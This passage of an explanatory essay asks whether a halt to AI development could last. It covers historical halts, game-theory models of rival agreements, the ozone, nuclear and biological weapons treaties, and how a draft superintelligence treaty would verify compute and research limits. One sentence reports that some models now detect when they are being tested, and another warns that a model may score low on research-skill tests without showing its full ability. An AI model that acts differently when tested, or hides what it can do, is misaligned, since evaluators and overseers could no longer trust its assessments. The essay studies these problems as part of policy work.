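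Habit and a loss of expertise are strong forces for keeping a halt in place, but they don't guarantee that it will last. The United States prohibited alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban 14 years later. Millions of Americans had kept drinking, so the ban had not created a habit of doing without alcohol or a shortage of people who could make it. Habit can also weaken a halt, because people who have grown up without an accident may see no reason for the rules that prevented one.

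Lost skills, vested interests and habit help sustain a halt, but mostly in the countries that observe it. Falling costs and rising value weaken it everywhere, including in countries that never joined. A halt can therefore become more secure at home and less secure abroad. This happened in Japan, where no lord was preparing to break the shogun's rules when Perry arrived. The yearly risk that such a halt ends may fall for decades and then rise sharply. If the technology is getting cheaper elsewhere, fifty years without a failure are therefore weaker evidence that the halt will last than the survival formula suggests.

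### Catching up after a pause

Some people worry that a halted technology will advance suddenly when the halt ends. During the halt, its most important input may keep improving, as engines did for cars or as chips would for AI. When work resumes, developers can use years of improvements all at once. Barnett thinks fear of such a jump could prolong a halt, because governments would hesitate to lift it.

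AI Impacts looked for cases in which technological progress was steady, paused because of an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then became unusually fast. It searched several hundred graphs from 21 of its own case studies and a database with 135 entries, most of which record cost and production over time. It found one case, the land speed record.

Drivers stopped breaking the land speed record when the Second World War began in 1939. Apart from a new record in 1947, they made little progress until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, and a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose very quickly for the next two years but did not quite reach the old trend. Record-breaking cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars and have almost no economic use. If they had been more valuable, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner, and the jump in speed would have been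 smaller.

Other apparent examples of progress leaping ahead after a pause turned out to be something else. Progress in optical fibres paused and then caught up with its earlier trend, but the pause came from a technical problem that required three changes at once. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that years of industrial progress had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper. AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI progress would be more likely to continue at a similar or slower rate than to leap ahead.

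This evidence is weaker than the several hundred graphs suggest. Few of the technologies in them had ever stopped because of a war or a ban, and AI Impacts does not count how many had. If only five had, one leap would be a rate of 20 percent. The search also excludes pauses with internal causes, such as the one in neural networks, which Maas thinks early commitments to other methods may have delayed by decades. Once researchers trained neural networks on graphics chips that had improved in the meantime, progress was extremely fast, which is the kind of leap people worry about.

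The size of the leap depends on how much the input improves during the halt, and a ban can slow that improvement by removing customers. Suppose the price of an input normally halves every three years. After a 15-year halt, developers could buy 32 times as much for the same money. But if the halted technology had been the input's main customer, and the price now halved only every six years, they could buy less than six times as much. An input with other customers can keep improving, as jet engines did whether or not anybody raced cars, because air forces and airlines were paying for them.

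## What agreement between rivals a lasting halt requires

A country that gives up a technology alone still faces rivals who keep it. Rivals can avoid that problem by halting together, but only if their agreement is self-enforcing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when such an agreement is possible.

### Two games

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, can each build a powerful technology or choose not to. In each cell of the table, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets. The numbers are invented.

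| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to build the technology. If B refrains, A gets a payoff of 5 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and nothing by refraining. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and B is in the same position. So both build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refrain doesn't solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking the promise.

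Now suppose the technology might cause a disaster that would hurt both countries equally, whoever built it. The expected harm to each country (the chance of the disaster multiplied by the damage) is 3. Subtracting 3 from both countries' payoffs in every outcome where somebody builds gives a different game.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A builds | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

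A now prefers to refrain if B refrains, but still prefers to build if B builds, because it then faces the danger either way and can at least get the benefits. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither country gains by cheating a partner who complies, so each mainly needs reassurance that the other will comply.

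With these numbers, A should refrain if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. The threshold is 1 ÷ (expected harm − 1), so an expected harm of 11 would lower it to 10 percent. If the expected harm were 2 or less, even certainty that B would refrain would give A no reason to do the same, and the countries would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How beliefs about the danger change the game

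The two tables could describe how two governments see the same technology. If a disaster would lower each country's payoff by 100, a government that puts the chance of one at 1 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma, and a government that puts it at 3 percent is in a stag hunt. The less worried government will build whatever the other does, and the more worried one, knowing this, will build too.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that design their own successors. In the model, starting such a process brings a benefit of 1 to the side that starts it and does expected damage r to both sides. If two processes do twice the damage of one, both sides gain if both go ahead when r is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, each side should hold back whatever the other does, because the damage it would do to itself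 exceeds the benefit.

If a second process adds no danger, for example because such processes either always end in disaster or never do, an r above 1 instead produces a stag hunt. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well enjoy a few too, since the house will burn down regardless. He finds it odd that they would ever get into this situation, because not lighting candles seems the natural starting point. His best explanation is that both are in the habit of lighting small candles, which has always been safe, and then one day the shop has only large ones.

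When the danger is slight, rivals may have nothing to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two careless developers each earn 2 a round and two careful ones each earn 1. Over the whole race, two careful developers can expect 59 each, while two careless ones can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding an accident. Both therefore do better by being careful only if the risk of an accident exceeds about 13 percent.

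Rivals are rarely equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who can each pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for those who race. If both think a catastrophe would do enough harm, each pauses out of self-interest. If both think the harm would be small, they race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. In between, they may be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard can win only if the leader pauses. The 15 percent comes from surveys of experts who disagree widely, so the model is more useful for showing how the incentives work than for predicting what any government will do.

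*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that if the winner takes nearly everything, the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to go ahead. The stag hunt table helps explain how both results are possible. If A is certain that B will build, A faces the expected harm of 3 whether or not it builds too, so the harm cancels out, as it would if it were 30. Danger restrains a country only if that country thinks its own restraint might prevent the disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race, so each side's pessimism can help bring about what it fears.

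### Repeated dealings

Two countries that play the prisoner's dilemma only once have no reason to refrain. But rivals usually deal with each other for decades, and each can punish tomorrow what the other does today. Suppose that each refrains until the other builds, and then builds forever. A country that complies gets the reward R in every round. A country that cheats gets the temptation T once and the punishment P in every later round. If w is the weight it places on the next round compared with the present one, complying is worth R ÷ (1 − w) and cheating is worth T + wP ÷ (1 − w). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

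w ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

In the first table T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so w must be at least 0.5. If T were 100, w would have to be at least 0.98. With one round a year, a government could have an annual discount rate as high as 100 percent and still comply in the first case, but only about 2 percent in the second. Political turnover also lowers w. A leader who has a 20 percent chance of losing office each year, and cares only about results while in office, cannot have a w above 0.8.

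A round lasts as long as it takes the other side to notice cheating and respond, and this time must be shorter when the technology is more valuable. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a country whose payoff from cheating is 5 would comply even if its rival needed 14 years to detect the cheating and respond. If the payoff were 100, the country would comply only if its rival could do so within about five months.

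The formula also assumes that the cheater can be punished. If a cheater keeps part of its lead after the rival responds, and so gets 2.5 a round instead of 1, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it still gets 3 or more, no weight is high enough, because cheating never leaves it worse off than complying. A country with a decisive military lead might prevent its rival from responding at all, so the game is in effect played only once.

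An agreement about such a technology therefore has to stop everyone well short of the finished product, so that a country that breaks out needs longer to finish than the others need to notice and act. This is hard to arrange. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that checks on research slow a race during development but make the last stage, when a participant is close enough to break out, less stable.

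### The least willing country

Adding more countries makes the problem harder. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described a weakest-link rule for some common goods, under which everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. A sea wall, for example, protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch. A halt follows this rule because one country can end it by building the technology.

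Hirshleifer found that people come closer to providing what they need under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets the result for everyone, than when contributions add up, because a member who shirks cannot count on the others to make up the difference. This is encouraging for a halt that every capable country wants, but not for one that a capable country opposes, because the others cannot offset that country's work on the technology by restricting their own further.

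A halt can fail even if every country cares only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine several actors who could each take some step alone. Each estimates how good the step would be for the world and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet with sulphate particles, and one does it after the other nineteen decide against it.

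These percentages assume that governments make mistakes independently, but governments that read the same research are likely to make the same ones. Actors can also correct for the problem by requiring a higher estimate before they act. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calls it a mistake to think that the curse applies to all agents without qualification. But the correction helps only if actors doubt their own judgement, and a government about to defy nineteen others may not.

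The same problem occurs in reverse when a treaty needs every country's signature, because one country that wrongly thinks a halt is a bad idea can block it. If the treaty can take effect without that country's signature, that country remains free to build the technology.

### Why large gains make wide agreements harder

According to the repeated-game formula, any number of countries can cooperate if they are patient enough. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that this is too optimistic because countries can renegotiate. When one of them cheats, the others are supposed to punish it by suspending their own cooperation. But this hurts them too, so they may prefer to forgive the cheater and continue cooperating. If a country expects to be forgiven, the threat of punishment does little to deter it from cheating.

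In Barrett's model there are N identical countries, and z of them cooperate. A country that defects gets bz, and one that cooperates gets dz − c, where c is the cost of cooperating. All of them can keep up full cooperation only if

N ≤ (b + c) ÷ d

For example, if b and d are 3 and c is 4, five cooperating countries would get 11 each. But the limit is 2.3, so no more than two countries can sustain full cooperation. To see why, suppose one of the five cheats, then makes amends by cooperating alone for a round while the other four defect. Those four get 3 each in that round, but they could get 11 each by skipping the punishment. In a second version of the model, where countries always keep the treaties they sign, two countries sign and get 2 each, while the other three stay out and get 6 each.

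Now let b and d be 1 and c be 149. All 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, because the punishers get 1 each whether they punish or forgive. But each country gains only 1 from cooperating, after subtracting its cost of 149. Barrett concludes that cooperation among many countries is hardest when they have the most to gain from it, because they would have to give up those gains to punish anyone.

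Two countries can always sustain cooperation in this model if they are patient. The success of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had only four members, fits this result. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* contrasts that treaty with agreements among many countries. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* says that Barrett had earlier predicted agreements would be "either broad but shallow or deep but narrow", and that decades of climate talks have confirmed this.

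In the model, countries are identical and cooperate either fully or not at all. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, assume that members cooperate only partially, and find that the group of members can be large and can grow over time. Partial cooperation is more useful for reducing pollution, where half the effort still does some good, than for halting a technology, because the halt fails once anyone builds the technology.

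Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that negotiators can also give too little thought to enforcement and membership. He criticises the drafters of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for concentrating on targets and timetables instead. In his view the two problems are linked, because the worst a member can do is behave as if it had never signed. A penalty big enough to deter countries from staying out is therefore big enough to deter cheating, but only if the other members can see the cheating.

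### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliges its members to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country eventually signed it, and its members have phased out 99.5 percent of these chemicals, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). On Barrett's theory, so many countries should be able to cooperate only if they gain little more by it than by acting alone. He argues that the ozone treaty met this condition because the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that each industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. Manufacturers also managed to develop substitutes. The treaty mainly had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it.

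The Montreal Protocol used the threat of trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out of the treaty or breaking its rules. Under *Article 4* (Ozone Secretariat), members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A non-member that proved it was following the rules could be exempted. Barrett considers the threat credible because members benefited from carrying it out, as the bans kept their own cuts from shifting business abroad. Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether they had mainly wanted to increase membership or to prevent factories from relocating. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted at restricting its trade, and Barrett says the hint worked.

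Members also pay poorer countries to comply. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on a fund of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

The most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol involved CFC-11, which manufacturers use to make insulating foam. Production should have stopped worldwide by 2010, but emissions began to rise again in 2012. By 2014 to 2016 they were 25 percent above their earlier average, and about 60 percent of the increase came from eastern China, according to Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021). Scientists discovered the rise in 2018 by measuring the air. After an international outcry, China announced stricter enforcement and more inspections, and global emissions dropped sharply by 2019. Two independent monitoring networks detected the drop, according to NOAA's *Discovery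 in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, so other countries did not have to rely on China's own reports.

It took about six years to discover the hidden foam factories. The world could tolerate that delay because a few such factories damage the ozone layer slowly and gain no lasting lead over anyone. The same delay would be disastrous for a halt on a decisive weapon.

Members have also changed the treaty as they learned more. Many of the substitutes were HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 members agreed to cut those too. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The checks still have gaps. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, do not match atmospheric measurements, and members at the 2026 meeting could not agree on arrangements for more monitoring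 stations or on new measures against smuggling.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the others get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 countries have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

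In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was one reason among several. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, whose protection provided much of the security that a South Korean bomb would have. Argentina and Brazil, which had each worried about the other's intentions, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. South Africa no longer expected a Soviet-backed attack and was approaching a change of government when it dismantled its six bombs, before joining the treaty in 1991.

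Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use. For material that could be used directly in a bomb, they aim to detect a diversion within about a month, since a prepared country might need only weeks to turn it into a weapon. But the inspectors at first focused on sites that members had declared, and Iraq, a member, hid a large nuclear programme from them until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but members do not have to sign it.

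Penalties are the weak point of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a breach to the United Nations Security Council, but each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto there, and a member can leave the treaty at three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council has imposed sanctions since then, but North Korea has kept its weapons, which make a military response far more dangerous. Some countries have acted outside the treaty to attack a suspected bomb programme before it produced a weapon, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

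The treaty is good evidence that many capable countries can do without a weapon that others have, but much weaker evidence that leading rivals can give one up together. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads after they signed it, and together had over 60,000 by 1986. Most countries that stopped had a powerful protector, or no enemy that made the bomb seem essential.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

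The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and now has nearly as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but provides for no inspections. Members are asked to exchange information once a year, and many do not. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

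The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought them unreliable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat.

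The American government suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States then complained to Soviet leaders in private, partly because they did not want to damage relations as the Cold War was ending. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. By then it had violated the convention for as long as the convention had been in force, and nobody had faced a penalty.

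Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed the same, they may have thought they were in a stag hunt in which the other side had already defected. Inspections of American laboratories might have reassured them, or at least removed an excuse for cheating.

Members began negotiating a system of inspections in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The objection had some force, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The convention bans germs and toxins according to their purpose and quantity, so an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory intends to do with a fermenter,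 which is harder than counting centrifuges.

### Conditions for a lasting agreement

These theories and cases suggest six conditions for a lasting halt among rivals. The Montreal Protocol comes closest to meeting all of them.

1. Members need to be able to define what they are giving up. CFC-11 is a single molecule, which a laboratory can identify in a sample of air. Where the forbidden thing differs from a permitted one only in its purpose, a member can get most of the way to it without clearly breaking the rules.

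2. Only a few countries should be capable of building the technology. In Barrett's model two countries can punish each other credibly when five cannot. A treaty with 190 members may really depend on three or four of them, though falling costs can add to that number.

3. Building the technology has to require something that others can see in time to respond, such as a large factory, a rare material or a gas that escapes into the air. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that the political feasibility of an agreement can hinge on whether states can tell if the others are complying.

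4. The penalty for cheating has to outweigh the gain, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. If cheating is worth 10 and the others catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 20. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 100. They must also be willing to impose it, which is most likely when they benefit from doing so, as with the trade bans on CFCs.

5. Countries that lose most from a halt need compensation or a substitute. The Montreal Protocol offered money and other chemicals, and American protection served a similar purpose for South Korea. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the country most in need of such an offer is the laggard, because a halt would make its inferior position permanent.

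6. Members need a way to renew their consent as governments and technology change. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to last 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But a halt that lapses unless everyone votes to continue it gives each member a regular chance to end it. The Antarctic mining ban avoids this by remaining in force while its members discuss changes.

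## Whether AI development could be halted for good

Most people who campaign for a halt to AI development don't want it to last forever. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

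### What the proposals would stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed plan, a draft treaty with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The halt they propose could last for decades. Governments might lift it once alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, had succeeded for years and experts agreed that its methods worked. Before lifting it, governments might also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.

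The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting every AI system, with no end date, to 10^27 calculations in training and 10^20 calculations per second when running. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith describes the aim as giving up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself.

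In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and Reason magazine objected in November that it would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. A later Congress could repeal either ban, so neither would be sure to last.

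The AI companies' proposals would slow development rather than stop it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what outsiders could track during a slowdown, such as the amount of AI research done by AI systems. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how far it surpasses people.

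According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But their limits could loosen as safety methods improve. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because a limit that companies set for themselves and may later loosen binds them only while they agree with it.

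OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. By then perplexity had fallen only from 2.7 to 2.1, so a small error in placing the limit could allow a large jump in ability.

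Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures but points out that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. If companies capped only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures the loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results.

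OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, even though this hurt its competitive position. A company can therefore stop alone for a short time, but the pause did not require its rivals to stop as well.

### How the draft treaty would work

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would begin with the United States and China, which would form an executive council and could each veto its decisions. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. Other countries would have a reason to join because members could keep and buy AI chips, while non-members normally could not buy them.

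The treaty would limit the number of calculations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit the model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, one thousandth of Aguirre's limit. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 calculations.

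Developers had already passed this limit when the treaty was drafted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, because better methods will let developers do more with the same number of calculations.

To enforce the ceiling, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. A hidden group of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24.

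Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This part of the plan looks practical because few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, ASML makes all the EUV machines, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work would help inspectors tell what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow cables, which would let people use existing AI but make it hard to train new models. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

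If members found a country working towards superintelligence, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project, for example by disabling its chips. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping any AI chips gives a cheater a head start. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using existing AI.

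The other weakness is that chips could be hidden. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 would be very hard to find.

### Checking a ban on research

Controlling chips would not be enough, because algorithmic progress has cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third each year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to monitor groups of chips a third as large each year. If they started with groups of 16 H100s, they would have to monitor single chips after about two and a half years, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore propose banning research into more powerful general AI, more efficient AI chips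 and ways of training AI on scattered hardware. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on this research. Research leaves fewer traces than a data centre, but researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a lot of computing power. The people with the skills to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and most of them would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

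Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, studied the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those methods took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small, and the draft treaty would leave groups twice that size unmonitored.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms and, for finding secret projects, has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors might also interview researchers and search buildings at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its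 members demand such searches, but no member has ever done so.

Companies that had openly worked on advanced AI would face closer supervision. An AI program could read all their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Full-time auditors could work inside the companies, as American regulators have kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Reviewers could also examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret project that found a better method on a few hidden chips could not then use it in large, monitored runs, where it would be most useful.

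Some of the other mechanisms are weak. Scher includes lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they work for screening staff. Chips that blocked unapproved models would resemble the locks on digital films and music, which people have often broken. Testing models for unexplained gains in ability would not reveal a project that kept its models secret, and some models now detect when someone is testing them.

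Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how well a research ban could be verified overall. He also warns that governments could misuse the same tools to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

### When AI systems do the research

A ban on research is easier to check while research depends on people. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty in 2025, they judged that existing models could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That judgement is becoming outdated. Anthropic reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

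Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project needs chips and a capable model but hardly any experts. This weakens the best method of detection, which is reports from insiders. If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 1,000 staff would almost certainly be exposed within the year, but one with ten would have about a 90 percent chance of staying secret. AI systems are also easy to copy, and smaller ones can run on ordinary computers.

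Automating research would help inspectors because they could read everything a declared AI system wrote, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a scientist wrote. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to monitor almost all chips to be confident that no AI system was doing forbidden research.

A treaty could try to keep AI systems from becoming good at research. Scher suggests that it might limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research skill. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a model might score low only because the testers had not found the right way to use it.

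Even a willing company can be hard to assess. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had seen that evidence and still found much of it open to several interpretations. Inspectors from a rival country, whose own government would be one of the competitors, would be less welcome.

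### Does a lasting halt need a police state?

Matthew Barnett thinks an indefinite halt to AI development would require something close to a world government with police-state powers. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will impose an indefinite pause, and argues that it would probably do more harm than good. He wrote the essay in 2023, before he co-founded Mechanize.

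Barnett argues that if AI could replace human workers, a country that broke the halt might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares this incentive with that of tax havens, which attract foreign money by taxing capital less than other countries do. Most governments would gain if every country taxed capital at a reasonable rate, but repeated efforts to stop tax havens have failed. If governments cannot prevent this, he argues, they will not prevent a country from breaking the halt for a much larger reward.

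Violating a ban would also get cheaper. Barnett thinks developers could eventually train an AI of human ability with about 10^24 calculations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The draft treaty's ceiling for legal training runs is also 10^24 calculations. He reasons that human-level AI might one day run on a consumer device, since a human brain runs on 12 watts. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people as well as large companies.

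To show how quickly an enforced price rise would disappear, Barnett supposes that an international ban made computing eleven times as expensive. The cost of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so hardware progress alone would cancel the increase in 7 to 10 years. AI chips have lately offered about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, which halves the cost every 2.6 years and gives a similar answer. Memory shortages are now pushing prices up, so costs may fall more slowly over the next few years.

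Algorithmic progress makes a much larger difference. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. Carlsmith and the draft treaty both use a later estimate for language models, with a halving time of about eight months and a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

| What continues to improve | Time until an elevenfold price rise is cancelled |
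|---|---|
| Hardware, at Barnett's historical rate | 7 to 10 years |
| Hardware, at about 30% a year | 9 years |
| Algorithms, at threefold a year | 2.2 years |
| Both, at these newer rates | 1.8 years |
| Both, at a tenth of these rates | 18 years |
| Both, at a hundredth of these rates | 176 years |

The threefold figure may now be too low. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024, the best score on Epoch's index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. That score reflects larger training runs as well as better methods, so it is only indirect evidence about algorithms.

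The last two rows of the table show why a ban on research matters so much. If Scher is right that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent, and if progress fell in proportion, the price rise would last for decades or longer. Progress would probably fall by less than that, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work and AI systems could replace some of those who stopped. But Barnett's shortest times apply only to a ban that doesn't restrict research.

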